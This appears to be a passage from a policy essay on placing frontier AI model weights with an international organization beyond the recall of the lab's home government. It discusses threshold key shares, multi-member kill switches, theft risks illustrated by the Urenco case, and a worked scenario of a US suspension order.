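Suppose n governments hold one share each and it takes t shares to open the files. A group of b allied governments cannot open the files alone if t is greater than b, and cannot stop the others from opening them if t is no more than n − b. With 20 members and a group of six, t could be any number from 7 to 14. The US then could not read a stored copy by itself or lock the others out. But this does not protect the copy in California, because the lab has to decrypt that copy to work on it.

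Forethought's proposal for kill switches needs similar care, because giving one to every founding member would let the US shut down the computers at the seat, which it cannot otherwise do. Requiring several members to act together would reduce this danger but slow a shutdown in an emergency.

Finally, the client could hire labs from several countries. This works if each lab can do the whole job, but it can backfire if they split the work. If a US lab trains the model, a British lab tests it and a French lab writes the software to run it, any of the three governments could stop the project, much as Germany could stop a French vehicle over its gearbox. Keeping a second lab ready to take over is safer, but the client has to pay for skills it may never need. If the second lab uses the first lab's American technology, US export controls may cover its work too.

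### A copy that the home state cannot recall

These protections also weaken security. If a US lab discovers that its model can help design a pathogen, the government can order the lab to fix or withdraw the copy in California, but it cannot order an immune organization to do the same in Europe. Even the host state's police could not enter the organization's premises without permission. If someone steals the weights from its seat, no government can recover every copy.

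Sharing a technology among several countries gives a thief more places to look for it, and Urenco shows the risk. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project and took secret designs home, where they helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. Urenco's partners later supplied centrifuges to a French plant as sealed "black boxes", so the operator could use them without learning how they worked.

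A lab could deliver a model in a similar way, on locked hardware that runs the weights without letting the client read them. This would make theft harder, but the client could not repair or improve the model without the lab, so the client would gain little independence from the lab's home government.

If US officials know before the first delivery that they cannot recall a model, they have a stronger reason to block its export, so a client that insists on complete protection may never receive one. The client could instead offer the US a place on the security team at the seat and a way to request the model's withdrawal. For example, any seven of the 20 members could take the model offline for 30 days, and 14 could order its destruction. The US would have to persuade six other governments that the danger was real, which might take too long if someone was already using the model to attack a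 power grid.

### The invented example with new terms

Suppose the organization and the lab in the running example agree to the following terms:

- The US joins the treaty, and Congress permits the lab to share the project's technology with the client. The president can suspend this permission for 30 days by certifying a specific danger, and needs a new law to suspend it for longer.
- The lab's 100 employees at the seat join the organization's staff for two years. They can stay if the lab calls them back.
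- The lab sends its latest weights, code and notes to the seat every week. The client pays for each finished version on delivery.
- Ten of the members' 20 key shares open the backup copies at the seat, and seven members can take the model offline for 30 days.

A letter like the one Anthropic received arrives on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, which is 11:21 p.m. at the seat. The lab is 11 weeks into the 13 it needs for a new version and has 90 minutes to comply. Its lawyers think the letter is unlawful because the president has not certified anything, but the managers obey it anyway. They tell the client, cut off its access to the American servers, and stop the weekly transfer. The president signs the certificate the next morning, which settles the legal argument for 30 days.

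On Saturday the model at the seat is still running. The client also has the unfinished version from the week before, which it could complete if it had enough chips. If the lab calls its 100 engineers home and 60 stay, the client has 110 people, including its original 50 staff. Some of the Americans will leave because they worry about future security clearances.

| On the day of the order | Original contract | New terms |
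|---|---|---|
| Model at the seat | Still runs | Still runs, with recent code and notes |
| People the client can keep | 80, if all 30 foreign persons join it | 110, if 60 of the 100 stay |
| Next version | Blocked | Blocked, but the client has an unfinished copy |
| Payment for that version | $100 million already paid | Nothing paid yet |
| Model on the lab's US servers | Cut off | Cut off |
| Client data held by the lab in the US | Open to American demands | Open to American demands |

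If the US lifts the order after 18 days, as it did for Anthropic, the client gets its new version a few weeks late. If Congress extends the suspension for nine months, the client misses three versions and has to rely on what its 110 people can build. It may also have trouble buying American chips.

The weekend would be more dangerous if the government were right about the model. The client would be running a faulty system while the order stopped the engineers in California from explaining how to repair it. Seven members could take the system offline, but might not agree before Monday. The statute should let the lab send safety repairs and warnings even during a suspension. The US would have little reason to oppose this, since the repairs and warnings would reduce the danger from a copy that the US could not recall.
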